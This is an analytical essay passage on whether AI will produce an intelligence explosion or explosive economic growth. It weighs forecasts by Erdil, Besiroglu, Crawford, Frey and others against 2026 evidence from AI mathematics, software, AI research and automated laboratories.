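However, we can't show that an input is unimportant if it never varied. Suppose a farmer gives every field the same amount of water for thirty years and changes only the fertiliser. He will attribute every difference in yield to fertiliser, but he can't learn from his records what would happen if he doubled the water or turned it off. Similarly, Vinding's history shows that vast progress is possible without better brains, but not that better brains would have added little.

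A thought experiment suggests that mental ability matters. If everyone's brain had run fifty times more slowly since 1700, and nobody had been cleverer than today's average person, progress would surely have been much slower. But brains fifty times faster than ours might not have made progress fifty times faster, because something other than thinking might then have limited it.

Vinding also cites arithmetic, an ability that did vary. Computers have been far better at it than people since about 1950, and their lead has grown, yet world economic growth fell from over 5 per cent a year in the 1960s to about 3 per cent in the 2010s. This is a fair objection to anyone who expects a burst of growth whenever machines surpass people at something. But arithmetic is a narrow skill, and people still had to do the weak-link tasks around it. A machine that could do all the mental work would leave fewer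 of those tasks, so computing since 1950 is only a rough guide to the effects of such a machine.

### The "horsepower explosion"

Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, took part in the same interview. He and Erdil had just started Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and Patel had invested in it. Besiroglu said talking about an intelligence explosion was like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Physical power increased sharply, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities changed at the same time, and he thinks those changes may have mattered as much.

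The historical evidence mostly supports him, since steam was slow to raise British productivity and powered machinery accounted for only a minority of the labour saved in American factories. But the comparison is weak in one respect, because more horsepower helped people build better engines but could not design them, while Good's argument depends on intelligent machines designing better ones.

Besiroglu and Erdil doubt that this loop would run quickly without other changes. AI researchers need not only ideas to test but also computers to run the experiments. Besiroglu pointed out that AI software began improving faster at about the time developers began using far more computing power. The big advances have also come mostly from companies with many chips.

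Patel replied that two things can rise together without one causing the other. He also mentioned a survey by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in which AI researchers said they would make about a third of their usual progress with a thirtieth of their computing power. If that is right, thirty times as many researchers sharing the same computers would make ten times as much progress. Erdil objected that a researcher short of computing power today still benefits from the discoveries of better-equipped colleagues. If every researcher had a thirtieth as much, nobody would be making those discoveries, and no one has tested how much progress the field would make then.

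Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gave about a 10 per cent chance that progress in AI software would become ten times faster within a decade. Theயspeed-up would have to last at least a few months, while the world's stock of computing power no more than doubled. He admitted that his arguments against such a speed-up were not very strong, and thought it about as likely as not if those arguments failed. Besiroglu said that existing estimates of the returns to software research were ambiguous, since some imply acceleration and others only steady exponential growth.

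### Growth from the number of AI workers

Despite these doubts, both men expect explosive growth, which they define as at least 30 per cent a year. The world economy has grown at about 3 per cent a year in recent decades. Their reasoning depends mainly on how many AI workers there could be, rather than on how clever those workers are.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, used a standard formula for output:

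output = technology × workers^0.7 × capital^0.3

If a country doubles its machines and buildings but has the same number of workers, output rises by only about 23 per cent, assuming that output scales with capital to the power of 0.3. If it doubles its workers too, output doubles. Investors today can buy more machines but can't increase the number of people. Once an AI system can do a worker's job, they can expand the workforce by paying for more AI systems. Erdil contrasts this kind of growth with China's, which was around 10 per cent a year while the country accumulated capital quickly without a comparable increase in its workforce.

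How fast the economy grows then depends on what an AI worker costs and how much of its income the economy invests. By their calculation, growth exceeds 30 per cent a year if:

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (share of income invested)^(10/7)

One calculation, based on an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, puts the cost of computing hardware of that capacity at about $15,000. At that price, an economy has to invest only about 20 per cent of its income, which many countries already do. The calculation assumes no improvement in technology and AI workers no more productive than the average American worker.

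However, the result is sensitive to the cost of an AI worker. At $150,000, the same formula would give growth of about 6 per cent a year with a fifth of income invested, which would be remarkable for a rich country but not explosive.

The assumption that AI software uses computing power as efficiently as the brain was also far from true in 2025. In the interview, Besiroglu said a leading AI chip cost about $30,000 and could roughly match the brain's speed. If it earned an American wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year, it would pay for itself in well under a year. But Erdil himself estimated that such chips were earning only about $10,000 a year each, so they would take three years to pay for themselves even if electricity were free.

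Research would add to this growth. In their models, doubling the research effort eventually raises technology by about 25 per cent, even after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. An economy that doubled its workers, capital and research would therefore produce 2 × 1.25, or 2.5 times as much. It could then invest more than before, so the next doubling would take less time. Today the limited supply of human workers and researchers prevents this.

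Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections and estimated about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They took regulation most seriously, since governments had managed to stop human cloning. They gave less weight to general appeals to bottlenecks, because few critics calculate how much growth a particular bottleneck would still allow.

Patel asked whether adding a million copies of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, would raise growth more than adding a million ordinary people. Erdil agreed that it would, and by a lot. But he argues that growth could become explosive without any von Neumanns, with enough ordinary workers and enough capital for them to use.

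### How the 2025 forecasts have fared

Erdil expected that by about 2045 AI systems would be able to do everything a remote worker does, and Besiroglu expected this around five years sooner. According to the *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil's median date for American economic growth above 5 per cent a year was between 2055 and 2060. It is too early to check these dates, but they also made claims about the near future.

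Erdil thought AI systems would probably be able to book a flight by the end of 2025. They could, though not always reliably. He also mentioned that Anthropic's model Claude had spent 48 hours stuck in a cave in an old Pokémon game, even though it could explain how to get out. A few weeks later, Google's Gemini finished a game from the same series with the help of extra software. That doesn't meet the test Besiroglu had set, which was to finish an unfamiliar game released after the model's training, with no guides online.

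The two men also said that no reasoning model had come up with a mathematical idea that a mathematician would find even slightly interesting. That judgment of AI in mathematics is out of date, because AI systems have since proved new results, though proving a theorem is not the same as inventing a useful concept.

Their predictions about revenue have done worst. Erdil predicted that the growth rate of AI revenue would fall by around 30 per cent each time revenue doubled, much as growth slows in most industries. At the time, the whole AI industry was earning perhaps a few tens of billions of dollars a year. Schubert (2026) argued in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* that growth was still extremely strong and that anyone who expected a dramatic slowdown now had to justify it. One reader added that Anthropic's annualised revenue had tripled in one quarter and was reportedly near $45 billion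 by early May 2026. Another objected that the trend doesn't show why revenue is rising. A product can earn a great deal without being close to able to replace all remote workers, and Besiroglu had said in advance that even $100 billion a year for OpenAI would not change his mind much, although $500 billion would.

Evidence from software engineering is mixed. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu wrote in *How to fully automate software engineering* (2025) that AI models only assisted engineers and needed close supervision. In 2026 Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported that AI systems could often complete very large programming jobs if the results were easy to check. Its author roughly doubled his estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, to a little under 30 per cent.

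Messier work was still much harder for AI. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026) noted in April that AI systems were failing at more than 95 per cent of remote freelance projects. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) counts the gap between clean and messy tasks among the largest open questions in forecasting AGI. Erdil and Besiroglu had predicted this gap, arguing that a person who does well in programming contests usually has many other skills a good engineer needs, while an AI system may not.

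Most forecasters have moved towards earlier dates. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) collected published forecasts and found that everyone who changed theirs between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. In an earlier discussion, *AI Timelines*, Erdil's median for when 99 per cent of remote jobs could be automated was 40 years away, but by 2025 he put full automation about 20 years away. So far, he and Besiroglu look too cautious about revenue and about tasks that are easy to check, and broadly right about messy ones. If AI workers arrive sooner than they expected, their model implies that fast growth will too.

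### When thinking is not the slow part

Other writers doubt that faster or better thinking would speed up progress very much. In 2008 Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine Wired, criticised "thinkism", his term for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued that nobody could cure ageing just by thinking about what we already know, however cleverly. Someone would have to run experiments on living cells and people, and these take time.

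In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asks how much more a field would achieve with more intelligence if everything else stayed the same, much as economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker on the same land. He lists several possible limits on the gain, including slow physical processes, missing data, inherently complex problems, and laws and customs. Even so, he thinks powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years.

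Jason Crawford argued for a slower timetable in Roots of Progress (2024), based on the history of steam and electricity. Newcomen's engine was pumping out mines in 1712, but it took more than fifty years for factories to use steam widely and about a hundred for steam to move ships and trains. Two centuries after Newcomen, horses were still pulling ploughs because steam engines were too heavy for the soil. Railways increased the number of horses at first, since passengers and goods needed them to get to and from the station. Electric motors took about fifty years to transform factories, partly because owners had to rebuild the factories to give each machine its own motor.

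Crawford therefore expects the transition to AI to take decades, although he thinks lasting growth of 10 per cent a year or more could follow. His cases are good evidence that people need time to reorganise work around a new machine, but weaker evidence about a machine that could help them reorganise it, which the steam engine could not do.

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey challenged Good's "last invention" idea in the Taipei Times in 2026. Even if an AI system designs a promising drug, someone still has to run the clinical trials, manufacture the drug and win approval. Frey argues that as AI takes over the early stages, people will move to the stages that remain, and their judgement will become more valuable. He adds that machines would make people unnecessary only if they outperformed people using AI.

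Frey supports this with the game of go. The program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but in 2023 an amateur reliably beat leading programs by steering them into unusual positions. This shows that a system can be superhuman on average and still have a serious weakness. But researchers had used another computer program to find the weakness the amateur exploited, so his wins are weaker evidence for the value of human partners than they seem. In chess, people working with programs once beat programs playing alone, but human help now adds very little.

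Frey's argument about practical know-how fits the history better. Engineers came from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union to study Henry Ford's factories because drawings of the car did not explain how Ford's workers made it. Rivals found Toyota's methods hard to copy for a similar reason. Companies could try to record everything their workers do, but Frey doubts that workers would willingly give up what they know, and European privacy law would restrict the recording. Still, the visitors to Ford's factories learned much of his methods by watching. An AI system with cameras and robots might do the same, though perhaps not if it were confined to a data centre.

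### The limit on faster thinking

A simple calculation shows how much difference the slow steps could make. Let x be the share of a project's time that goes on anything other than thinking, and let thinking become k times as fast. If the steps happen one after another, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (x + (1 − x) ÷ k)

If machine intelligence makes part of the work k times faster, and the rest, which took a fraction x of the original time, is no faster than before, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/x, however large k becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

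Suppose a project takes ten years, six spent thinking and four waiting for experiments. If thinking becomes ten times as fast, the project takes 4.6 years, a speed-up of about 2.2 times. If thinking becomes instant, the project still takes four years, so the limit is 2.5 times. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from the first tenfold improvement in thinking speed.

| Share of time not spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times as fast | Limit however fast thinking becomes |
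|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 40% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

If AI sped up only the thinking in biological research, Amodei's forecast of a tenfold speed-up would require thinking to take up at least 90 per cent of the time now. That seems implausible, because biology depends so heavily on slow experiments. But Amodei also expects AI to change which experiments researchers run and how fast they run them.

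### Fewer, cheaper and faster trials

A better thinker may need fewer trials. Haber's measurements spared BASF many hopeless tests, and a drug company that chose only targets with genetic support would need far fewer attempts for each success. If thinking became instant, the ten-year project would still need four years of experiments. If better reasoning also halved the time spent on experiments, the project would take two years.

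Simulation could replace some trials with calculations. An engineer can test thousands of wing shapes on a computer before building one, because the physics of airflow is well understood. But a simulation's accuracy is limited by the knowledge used to build it. A computer model based on Parent's mistaken theory of the water wheel would have predicted only half the efficiency that Smeaton measured on a real one. Simulation is therefore likely to help least in fields such as the biology of ageing, where researchers most need new knowledge.

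Running trials side by side also saves time. BASF took nearly three years to carry out its 6,500 catalyst tests. With a hundred times as many reactors and workers, it could in principle have finished in less than two weeks, but Mittasch chose later tests based on earlier ones, so some had to wait for those results. Adding laboratories also cannot shorten a study that has to follow patients for five years.

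In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI research effort to grow far faster than the human workforce ever has. They think this could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, even though new ideas are getting harder to find. They accept that some experiments can't be hurried, but think abundant AI labour would find ways around many delays.

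More trials also need more equipment and more labor. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe where these might come from. They expect AI systems to direct human workers at first, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the human workers and build more robots and factories. They estimate that with current physical technology, this economy could double about once a year. Eventually, very small machines might copy themselves within days or weeks, as bacteria and some insects do.

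If the number of robots doubled every year, a million would become about a billion in ten years. Experience curves suggest that robots would get cheaper as more were built. But every doubling would need twice as much metal, energy and factory space, so a shortage of any of these could slow the growth. The stage of very small machines is the most speculative, because nobody has built a general-purpose machine of that kind.

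Erdil doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion, but he partly agrees with Davidson and Hadshar about robots. He told Patel that robot factories building more robot factories in a desert were much more plausible than an explosion in software alone. But he thought a single city could not sustain this by itself, because making chips depends on materials and equipment from all over the world. He expects AI to spread through the existing economy instead, because using its suppliers and customers is cheaper than replacing them.

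These views lead to different predictions, though some of the people who hold them would accept parts of the others.

| View | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Good and Yudkowsky: machines that improve machines | AI abilities move far beyond human ones soon after AI takes over its own design | AI does most AI research for years, but each improvement takes longer than the last |
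| Vinding: ability is one obstacle among many | Growth stays near past rates even when AI surpasses people at most mental tasks | World growth rises well above its 1960s rate and stays there |
| Erdil and Besiroglu: large numbers of AI workers | Growth of 30 per cent a year or more, but only after AI has automated much of the economy | AI software improves ten times as fast with little extra computing power, or cheap AI workers become common and growth hardly changes |
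| Kelly and Amodei: returns to intelligence vary | Large gains where experiments are quick and data plentiful, smaller ones elsewhere | Slow experimental fields speed up as much as mathematics and software |
| Crawford: big transitions are slow | Decades of gradual adoption, possibly followed by growth of 10 per cent a year or more | Most firms reorganise around AI within a few years and productivity jumps |
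| Frey: practical know-how is the bottleneck | People who can make things work in practice become more valuable | AI systems run factories and clinical trials well without experienced staff |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, Davidson and Hadshar: AI removes the physical limits too | A century of progress in a decade, with robots doubling about once a year | AI can do all mental work, but robot production still takes many years to double |

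## What AI has so far added to research and production

If slow experiments limit what faster thinking can achieve, AI should so far have helped most where people can test an idea in seconds, as programmers can, and less where they wait days for a result, as chemists often do. By December 2026 there was evidence from several points along this range. Many of the figures, however, come from the companies that sell the AI.

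### How AI itself improved

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods using ever more computing power had far outperformed methods built on human expertise. Researchers usually worked as if their computing power were fixed, so adding expert knowledge looked like the best way to improve a program. But computing kept getting exponentially cheaper, and the programs that could use more of it overtook the others. Sutton thought two kinds of method could keep making use of more computing power without limit: search, which tries many possibilities, and learning, which adjusts a program according to its results.

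An economist writing for Econlib in 2026 cites the chess program AlphaZero in support of Sutton. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, with no human openings or strategy to copy. David Silver and colleagues at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind reported in 2018 that it had played 44 million practice games. It then beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program, while examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. In terms of the bookkeeping formula, many trials in training had raised the chance that each trial in a real game was worth making.

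Language models also learn by a kind of trial and error, on a huge scale. During training, the computer predicts the next word of a text, compares its prediction with the real word, and slightly changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. People had to invent this method, which uses calculus to work out which way to change every parameter at once and so wastes far fewer trials than a millwright trying new wheels at random.

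The Econlib economist thinks human insight still matters but now goes into shaping how a system learns, for instance by having people rate a model's answers. This is consistent with Sutton's view, since he objected to building in knowledge of chess or grammar but not to having ideas about learning. Sutton's examples are mostly games, speech and images, where a computer can score a trial immediately or people have already produced a lot of data. They are weaker evidence about fields that lack both immediate scoring and plentiful data.

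### Proofs that a computer can check

Checking a long mathematical proof can take experts months. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, lets a computer check every step instead.

In October 2025, researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrongly announced that its model GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had only found existing papers that solved them, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains. Within a year, AI systems were solving Erdős problems that really were open.

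Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the most transparent test. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose 68 he considered significant and difficult from the 652 still open. Five AI models each got one attempt at every problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and had to write a proof or disproof in Lean. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

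Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, usually with larger budgets. The results of all its attempts help separate the effect of repetition from the effect of ability.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| The other 63 | 0 of 172 | – |

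Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, while all 172 attempts at the unsolved problems failed. If each of those attempts had had even a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance of 172 failures would have been only about 3 per cent. Running the same model a few more times therefore adds little for most problems. Letting it work for longer helped more, since every solution to problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than the $300 allowed in the official test.

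This progress was expensive. The official run solved two problems for about $20,000, or $10,000 each. The extra attempts solved three more for roughly $200,000, or about $67,000 each.

A better model seems to have achieved more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them by a newer OpenAI model. The comparison somewhat overstates that model's advantage, because OpenAI did not have to keep to Epoch AI's budget or write every proof in Lean.

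### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI released the newer model's results on 6 October 2026, as 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives only a rough estimate of the success rate, about 9 per cent, because a group of results is not the same as a solved problem. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough.

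OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took computing power equal to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that the company also said most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (an AI system that works through a task in many steps by itself). If these self-reported figures are right, most of the results did not come from thousands of attempts at the same problem. The model presumably tried and dropped many ideas within each attempt, and OpenAI tried it on thousands of problems, so the number of results reflects many trials. But the quality of what a single attempt could achieve seems to be due more to better reasoning.

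Not all of the results will turn out to be correct. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof. If the main results are the 372 groups, a computer has checked about 156 of them.

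The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but he expects some of the unchecked proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Without those problems, nobody outside the company can tell which kinds are still too hard for the model.

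Experts also disagree about how much the results matter. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in number theory and found only seven notable and one formally verified. But the release also covered 16 problems on which Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields Medal winner, had worked for years, according to e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*. If Buzzard's sample is typical, the evaluation still produced dozens of notable results.

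### Larger searches and harder proofs

A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that the same model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is whether the equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions, and it carries a prize of $1 million. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that, according to OpenAI, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. The e15 article says around ten thousand agents worked on it together. If they all ran for the full 88 hours, they did about a century of work between them. Both reasoning and the scale of the search must have mattered.

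Shared knowledge may have mattered too. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were also working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that the company denies this.

The Navier–Stokes result also shows that a Lean check may not verify the written proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The answer is therefore probably right, but readers cannot rely on the Lean check to confirm the paper's argument.

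In late October OpenAI claimed a proof of the first half of another prize problem, on the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four known forces. Five physicists whom OpenAI had convened accepted the Lean version on 10 November, but said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that the proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to formulate the official problem, believes ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. If he is right, progress had been limited by a shortage of labour more than of genius, and the model supplied something close to more people thinking.

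People still had to recognise the importance of what the model had proved. In early December New Scientist reported that outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, had noticed that one of OpenAI's proofs also settled a harder problem in computer science. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* says nobody had set the model that problem.

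Mathematical results add to production only when people can use them. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that on 24 November OpenAI published proofs of faster ways to do two of the most common calculations in computing. One is the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies and is used in phones and medical scanners. For n data points, the number of steps would fall from about n × log n to about n × √(log n). With a million points, log n is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the new method would need roughly a quarter as many steps, if each step were as simple as before.

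The other result concerns multiplying large tables of numbers, which takes up much of the computing in AI. The work would grow as the table's width to the power of 2.25, compared with about 2.37 for the previous best theoretical methods. Engineers never used those earlier methods because they save work only on impractically large tables. Root.cz notes that both results' practical value will depend on how well they run on real hardware.

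### From faster code to finished software

The speed of code is nearly as easy to check as a proof in Lean. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported how much its Claude models could speed up code for training an AI model. The speed-up rose from about 3 times to about 52 times over successive models. These are the company's figures for its own product. The increase probably reflects both more trials and better reasoning, because a model can change the code, time it and keep what works, and a better model has a better idea of what to change. Training code is only one part of developing a model, so the result does not mean that Anthropic develops its models 52 times as fast.

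The gain is much smaller by the time software reaches users. In a study reported by MIT Sloan in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding increase in downloads. If releases rose by 30 per cent because writing code became 2.8 times as fast (a 180 per cent increase) and nothing else sped up, then about 64 per cent of the work on a release must have been something other than writing code, such as deciding what to build and testing it. By the 1/x bound, even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 56 per cent.

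This calculation is rough because the 180 per cent is the top of a range, the extra activity may include code that nobody needed, and a release can also become larger or better. But the downloads suggest that a lack of code was not what limited the use of most of this software. The gain seems to be mainly in the number of trials, with little sign that the average trial became more valuable.

### AI research and its feedback

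AI research is harder to score than a program's speed, because someone has to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further test on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

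Two papers are too few to give a success rate. Authors may be hard to please when someone else answers their question, but these authors knew the subject well enough to spot a weak result. The agents made the experiments easier to run but did not match the researchers' judgement of what would count as an answer, so they helped more by increasing the number of trials than by improving the reasoning.

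In a broader measure of its own research, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, but found no sustained doubling in the pace of development. Both findings are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading the work. The findings can both be true, because even if AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude could also lead a piece of work without doing it quickly.

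These figures bear on Good's argument that machines improving machines would lead to an explosion. People often call this recursive self-improvement. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, notes that some writers use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential or fully autonomous. METR prefers to ask how strong the feedback is, and whether it is enough for "self-sustaining acceleration".

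Some simple arithmetic shows what that would take. Suppose that when AI doubles in capability, research goes s times as fast, while the next doubling takes d times as much work because the easier ideas are gone. Then:

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × (d ÷ s)

If s is larger than d, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the acceleration sustains itself. If s is 1.3 and d is 2, each doubling takes about 54 per cent longer than the one before, unless the company adds people or computers. The feedback still helps in the second case, but it only makes the slowdown smaller.

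AI companies have been adding computers very quickly, so a steady pace of progress does not show that feedback is sustaining it. The lack of a doubling at Anthropic does not show that feedback is weak either, because the share of work that Claude leads rose from almost nothing in six months and the effects may take time to appear. Public evidence clearly shows that AI helps with AI research, but it does not yet show that s is larger than d.

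### Proteins, enzymes and robot laboratories

In the physical sciences, AI's best-known success depended on trials that other people had already done. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Finding that shape by experiment often takes months or years. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which John Jumper and colleagues described in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), can often predict it within minutes or hours, nearly as accurately as an experiment.

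DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, an archive that opened in 1971. At $100,000 per structure, a commonly used estimate, the measurements would have cost about $17 billion. AlphaFold also compares a protein with related ones from other species. If two amino acids far apart on the chain tend to change together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit the other.

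AlphaFold combined a better method of reasoning with the results of half a century of trials. DeepMind could not have trained such a system in a field without decades of comparable measurements. Biologists can now skip many experiments, but a drug company still has to test whether blocking a protein helps patients.

A dispute in September 2026 raised the same question about credit. Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions). A group in Copenhagen told the New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have reasoned well about the evidence, but much of the discovery came from the group's laboratory work. The company's announcement is not enough to settle how much each contributed.

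Robots can also make new trials faster. *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger et al., 2020) describes a robot at the University of Liverpool that moved around an ordinary laboratory, testing mixtures that use light to produce hydrogen from water. It ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a mixture six times as active as the one it started with. BASF's staff had run roughly 50 catalyst tests a week. The robot's software chose the next mixtures from earlier results, without using any knowledge of chemistry, so nearly all of the gain came from running more trials and choosing them with statistics.

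In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to find a cheaper way of making a protein using the contents of broken-up cells. Over six rounds the laboratory tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures, over five times as many as BASF had tested in its first three years. By the companies' own account, the cost of producing the protein fell by 40 per cent. The result covers only one protein, and people still had to handle some of the materials. Better reasoning probably contributed, since GPT-5 could draw on published chemistry when it proposed mixtures, but there was no comparison run of 36,000 mixtures chosen without it.

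Checking results can become the slow step even in a robot laboratory. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, mixes and heats powders to make new solid materials, then uses software to identify the product from the way it scatters X-rays. Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported in 2023 that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, though only 37 per cent of the 355 recipes it tried had worked. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues rechecked the X-ray data by hand and concluded in 2024 that the lab had not discovered any new materials. They thought the software had misread many of the patterns, and that most of the supposedly new compounds were known ones with their atoms arranged less regularly.
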